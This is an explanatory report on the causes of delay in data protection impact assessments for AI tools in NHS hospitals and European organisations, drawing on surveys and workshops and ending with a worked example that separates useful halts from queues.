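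The ICO says buyers must set out their requirements when they procure an AI system. It advises them to choose another product if they cannot tell whether the one they are considering would comply with data protection law. *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation*, which reports on a workshop about the NHS, recommends including procurement staff in AI project teams early, so that hospitals waste less effort on projects that cannot succeed.

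Starting an assessment early can make it look slower. If a tool is ready to launch on 1 September, an assessment that runs from January to the end of August takes eight months but does not delay the launch. Starting in August and finishing at the end of October takes only three months, but the launch is two months late. Managers who judge their privacy team only by the length of each assessment would favour the later start, even though it causes the delay.

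### No clear owner

The GDPR makes the controller responsible for the DPIA, but someone in that organisation has to do the work. Interviewees differed on whose job this was, naming project owners, DPOs, lawyers and security teams. An Estonian compliance expert described a case where there was no DPO and the task went to someone who seemed to understand DPIAs. Others said that employees put their main duties first and that nobody follows up on the agreed safeguards.

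In large organisations, assessments can stall because too many people have a say. *Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research* (Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about three trials of AI tools, each run at several NHS hospitals. Researchers had complained of unexpected delays, including in DPIA approval. The participants agreed on which professions should judge each type of risk, but job titles and committees differed between hospitals, so the right people had to be found again at each one. The organisers invited the participants, and the paper gives no durations, so it is better evidence of how delays arise than of how long they last.

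A German interviewee assigned roles with a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible for the work, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. For the note-drafting tool, the outpatient manager could be responsible for completing the DPIA and the medical director accountable for the decision. They would consult the DPO and the head of security, and inform the doctors. Each person needs a deputy and a deadline for replying. If someone misses the deadline, their silence should not count as approval, and the question should go to a more senior manager.

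### Too few privacy staff

A Lithuanian consultant told Wairimu and colleagues that "in 99% of the cases" a single person handles data protection. The figure is not a measurement, but it fits the survey, in which most respondents complained of a lack of time.

Even a small shortage of staff can produce a long wait. Suppose the hospital group's privacy office receives five assessments a month and can finish four. After a year, 12 are waiting. At four a month, a new request waits three months before anyone opens it, although the work on each assessment takes no longer than before.

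Better screening might reduce new requests from five to four a month. That would stop the backlog from growing, but the wait would still be three months. To shorten the wait, the office has to finish more assessments than it receives. If extra help let it finish six a month while five arrived, it would clear the backlog in a year.

An organisation could prioritise assessments of high-risk tools that have a fixed launch date, and reuse work from earlier assessments. In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, 41% of respondents used other DPIAs to find safeguards. Hiring consultants is less certain to help. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) covers 79 DPIAs that EU institutions sent to the EDPS, and none of the best practices it identified came from an outsourced assessment.

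### Slow and vague answers from vendors

An American consultant complained that vendors often make their privacy assessments deliberately vague, which makes it hard to check their practices or hold them to account. A specialist in Turkey had received both comprehensive and unacceptable assessments from vendors.

Most organisations ask vendors for information but do not work closely with them. In the survey, 86% of respondents requested information from outside processors, but only 38% involved third parties in describing the processing, and 14% had a processor on the DPIA team. The team therefore has to send a question, wait for the answer and ask again when it is incomplete. If each exchange takes two weeks, the hospital group's calendar, which allows six weeks for vendor evidence, has room for three exchanges, and each further one delays the whole assessment by two weeks.

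Precise questions reduce the number of exchanges with vendors. A vendor could answer "How do you protect logs?" with a brochure, but would need to give a number and a list of countries to answer "For how many days do your error reports keep transcript text, and in which countries can staff read them?" The group can also set a deadline for answers while several vendors are still competing for the contract.

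Sharing evidence between buyers would save even more time. The NHS procurement workshop proposed that purchasing frameworks hold vendors' DPIAs, model documentation and clinical evidence, so that each buyer does not have to request them. The NHS England registry of note-drafting tools already works in a similar way. Vendors' answers still have to be specific, because otherwise every hospital would have to ask the same follow-up question.

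### Disputes over roles and legal basis

Participants in the NHS workshop reported that hospitals disagreed about who was a controller and who a processor, and that these differences affected the chances of approval. A Dutch interviewee said that discussions between controllers and processors can make a DPIA long and complicated. Until the parties agree, they cannot finish the contract or decide who must assess what.

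AI makes such disputes more likely because one company often handles data for more than one purpose. In one of the ICO's examples, a company that trains its own model and lets clients query it is probably a controller for the training and a processor for the queries. If a provider keeps a separate model for each client, and an auditor can confirm that the separation is complete, the client is the only controller even when its data improves its own model. The parties should therefore decide the vendor's role separately for each purpose, because arguing over a single role for the vendor wastes time.

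How an NHS project is classified can also multiply the number of DPIAs it needs. For a research study, the sponsor is the controller and can write one DPIA covering every hospital involved. If the same work counts as local evaluation or ordinary care, each hospital is a separate controller and needs its own, so a project at 20 hospitals could need 20 DPIAs instead of one. Gilbert and colleagues note that hospitals disagree about how to classify some AI work, such as adjusting a tool to local patients before routine use. They suggest that the national research regulator give guidance on these borderline cases.

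Hospitals in the workshop also disagreed about whether data was effectively anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, or only pseudonymised. Yet only 14% of survey respondents listed unclear legal requirements among their three biggest challenges. Both findings can be true because lawyers at two hospitals may each find the law clear but interpret it differently, which becomes a problem only when they have to approve the same project.

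Doubts about data transfers outside the EU could delay an assessment in the same way, especially if a court ruling is pending, but none of these studies reports how often that happens. The hospital group can avoid some legal questions by dropping the purpose that raises them. For example, if the contract forbids the vendor to train on recordings, nobody has to find a legal basis for that training.

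### Reviews that wait for each other

Running the security review and DPIA one after the other adds weeks. A worse problem arises when each review requires the other to be completed first. Workshop participants reported that some hospitals would not approve an AI tool's clinical safety without an approved DPIA, while the DPIA could not be approved without clinical safety approval. Gilbert and colleagues call this "governance grid-lock".

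An AI tool can need checks of clinical safety, technical feasibility and cybersecurity as well as data protection. The workshop found that supporters of AI commonly see all of these checks as a data protection issue, so they blame the DPIA for delays that arise elsewhere.

Provisional findings can help when two reviews are each waiting for the other. The clinical safety officer could write, "Acceptable if doctors check every draft and the transcript stays available for seven days." The DPO could use that to assess the retention period and give provisional advice. Once each team had confirmed that the other's final version still met its conditions, management would approve both reviews at the same meeting.

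Supervisory authorities can also cause delays. The Dutch adviser wanted a binding deadline for their answers during prior consultation, so that organisations would not suffer from the authorities' staff shortages. The GDPR already sets one, although authorities can suspend it. Prior consultation probably explains few delays, since controllers rarely use it.

### Uses and products that change

Four interviewees said it is difficult to set the scope of a DPIA. The American consultant gave the example of an email system connected to 50 different processes, which leaves no obvious boundary for the assessment.

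A scope that grows during the assessment is worse, because it sends the team back to earlier steps. Suppose a department asks in week 12 of the hospital group's assessment to also use the tool for letters to family doctors. The team has to add new recipients, test the tool on a new kind of document and repeat the necessity test. If another department makes a different request in week 15, the assessment may never reach the DPO. Each request is reasonable and seems too small to justify a separate DPIA.

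The group can fix the scope at the start and put later requests on a list. It would finish the assessment for clinical notes, launch the tool with the other functions switched off, and then revise the DPIA for letters. This works only if the first use makes sense on its own. If the group plans to use the tool for letters from the first day, the initial assessment has to cover them.

Vendors can also reopen an assessment by changing the product. Microsoft added a new filter to Copilot while the Dutch public sector was still assessing Copilot. The hospital group could ask its vendor to give advance notice of updates and to keep one model version available until the decision. If the vendor won't keep a version available, the group should record the version it tested and repeat only the tests that an update could affect.

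### Which causes have good evidence

None of these studies reports how many weeks of a delay each cause accounts for. In the table, "good" means several sources report the cause, "moderate" means the evidence comes mainly from one workshop or one unusual case, and "plausible" means the mechanism makes sense but has little or no direct evidence.

| Cause | Evidence | Is it specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
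| Late start | Good that it is common, weaker on how much time it costs | No |
| No clear owner | Good | No |
| Too few privacy staff | Good | No, but unfamiliar technology adds to the work |
| Slow or vague vendors | Good, with dates from the Dutch Copilot case | Partly, because many vendors rent their models from others |
| Disputes over roles | Moderate | Partly, because vendors may want to train on customers' data |
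| Doubts about the legal basis | Moderate | Partly, for the same reason |
| Doubts about transfers | Plausible | No |
| Reviews that wait for each other | Moderate | Partly, because AI tools need more kinds of review |
| Growing scope | Plausible | Mostly a problem with general-purpose assistants and agents |
| Products that change | Plausible, with one documented case | Partly, because a model update can change the results without any visible sign |

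The best-documented causes of delay are mostly ordinary management problems. A hospital that cannot finish a DPIA for a booking system on time will probably also be late with one for an AI tool.

### Whether delay is waste or protection

People who regard the delays as waste can point to repeated work. Every hospital that buys the same tool has to find out for itself where the servers are. Some vendors and research teams in the NHS workshop had created a job just to complete and manage DPIAs, because the process differed at every hospital. One participant said it was easier to run a first-in-human drug trial than to evaluate an AI product already on the market. One interviewee, a French DPO, thought that requiring a DPIA on top of the GDPR's general risk assessment could burden small companies, and proposed a single assessment for everything.

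Many privacy professionals share part of this view. CEDPO's *Omnibus Survey Report* (2026) covers 672 responses to the EU's proposed reforms, mostly from people who work in data protection. Supporters of common EU lists expected fewer precautionary DPIAs. Supporters of a common template expected lower costs and fewer errors, especially in small companies. Critics feared rigid rules that would not suit every sector. Respondents also warned that reforms that seem acceptable individually could together weaken the GDPR.

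A common form may save less time than its supporters hope. The NHS already had a national DPIA template, but people at the workshop said few hospitals seemed to use it. Information governance staff explained that each hospital is legally responsible, so its forms reflect its own concerns, reading of the law and attitude to risk.

Many scholars and civil society groups are more worried that DPIAs are too weak. d.pia.lab warns against letting them become a mere compliance exercise, and wants more involvement of data subjects and public collections of results. The EDPS's survey supports this concern. It asked EU institutions for recent DPIAs after which they had decided not to consult the EDPS, and García Sánchez reports these results for the 79 it received:

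- 37 did not properly assess the risks to people's rights, and the survey criticises too much reliance on information security methods;
- 15 lacked the minimum content on necessity and proportionality;
- 45 documented some input from the DPO, whose advice controllers sometimes ignored or overruled;
- 3 documented that anyone had consulted representatives of the data subjects.

Nearly half of these DPIAs failed at their main task, and the institutions approved them anyway. However, most of the DPIAs may have been unrelated to AI, and missing records do not prove that no conversation took place.

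In contrast, 58% of the respondents to Hansen and colleagues' survey called their organisation's DPIAs good or very good, and only one person called them poor, but they were judging work they had taken part in. Outsiders can seldom check, since only 7% said their organisation published its results. Twelve of the 26 interviewees had no explicit standard for deciding whether a DPIA was good enough, and seven thought that the authorities enforced the rules weakly. A controller can therefore write, score and approve its own assessment without anyone outside the organisation reading it.

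Patients may want more checks as well. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026) describes discussions in which members of the public said patients should know when note-drafting tools are recording them and be able to refuse, particularly in sensitive consultations. The report on those discussions called for national oversight of data security, accuracy and staff training. If a national body checked the vendor's part of the assessment once, hospitals would repeat less work, which could satisfy some of the people who complain about paperwork.

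Some practitioners defend the delay because a stalled assessment may have found a real problem. A British adviser among the interviewees said they would stop a project if all of it was high-risk, and a Polish head of privacy blocks activities whose risks are too high. *Implementing Population Health Management (PHM) Across an Integrated Care System in England* describes a data-sharing programme in which 5–10% of family doctors' practices remained reluctant to join even after the region had agreed common rules. An interviewee said many feared that the regional health body would sell the data or use it to judge their performance. The resulting negotiations took staff away from other work, but a faster form would not have answered these serious questions about the purpose of the data sharing.

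That defence can also excuse poor management, because almost any delay looks like caution afterwards. Gilbert and colleagues report that information governance staff take on risk when they approve a project but rarely get credit for its success. Some researchers call these staff "blockers". This imbalance is a good reason not to, but it also gives staff an incentive to ask for one more document when they already have enough.

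The two sides are partly arguing about different problems. An assessment can be both slow and weak, since a DPIA does not improve while it sits unread for three months. Shortening that wait would not harm patients and could give the DPO more time to read. The two sides do disagree about whether to remove questions, consultations or whole assessments, and research cannot yet settle that. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies and found a shortage of evidence on how well such assessments work in practice.

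### Telling a useful halt from a queue

When an assessment halts for a useful reason, the team can state which risk to people is unresolved, who is working on it, and what answer would allow the project to continue, change or end. An assessment waiting in a queue has nobody working on it, and another month's wait would not change the decision.

The hospital group can apply this test by recording the reason for every week beyond its plan. Suppose the assessment takes 27 weeks instead of 16:

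| Extra weeks | What happened | Useful halt or queue? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The DPO was ill and had no deputy | Queue |
| 1 | The legal department wanted the data-flow description again on its own form | Queue, caused by duplication |
| 3 | The vendor removed pieces of transcript from its error reports, and the security team checked the result | Useful halt |
| 4 | The vendor twice answered a question about accents with a brochure, then sent its test results | A useful question, but mostly a queue |

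The work done in only three of the 11 weeks clearly protected patients. The group should appoint a deputy for the DPO and accept a single description of the data flows, but it need not ask fewer questions. The question about accents was a good one, but the group was wrong to let the vendor avoid it twice without setting a deadline.

A halt can be useful even if the project then goes ahead unchanged, as long as the doubt was reasonable when someone raised it and the answer could have changed the decision. If the vendor's results had shown equal error rates for all accents, the group would have launched the same tool with better evidence.

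A justified halt can also last longer than necessary. If the vendor promises to correct its error reports and nobody asks about them for two months, the original concern is still valid, but the lack of follow-up is now causing the delay. Each halt therefore needs a review date, when the person accountable for the decision chooses whether to continue the work, remove the function or look for another product. The ICO tells organisations to be ready to stop an AI system's deployment if they cannot make it comply.
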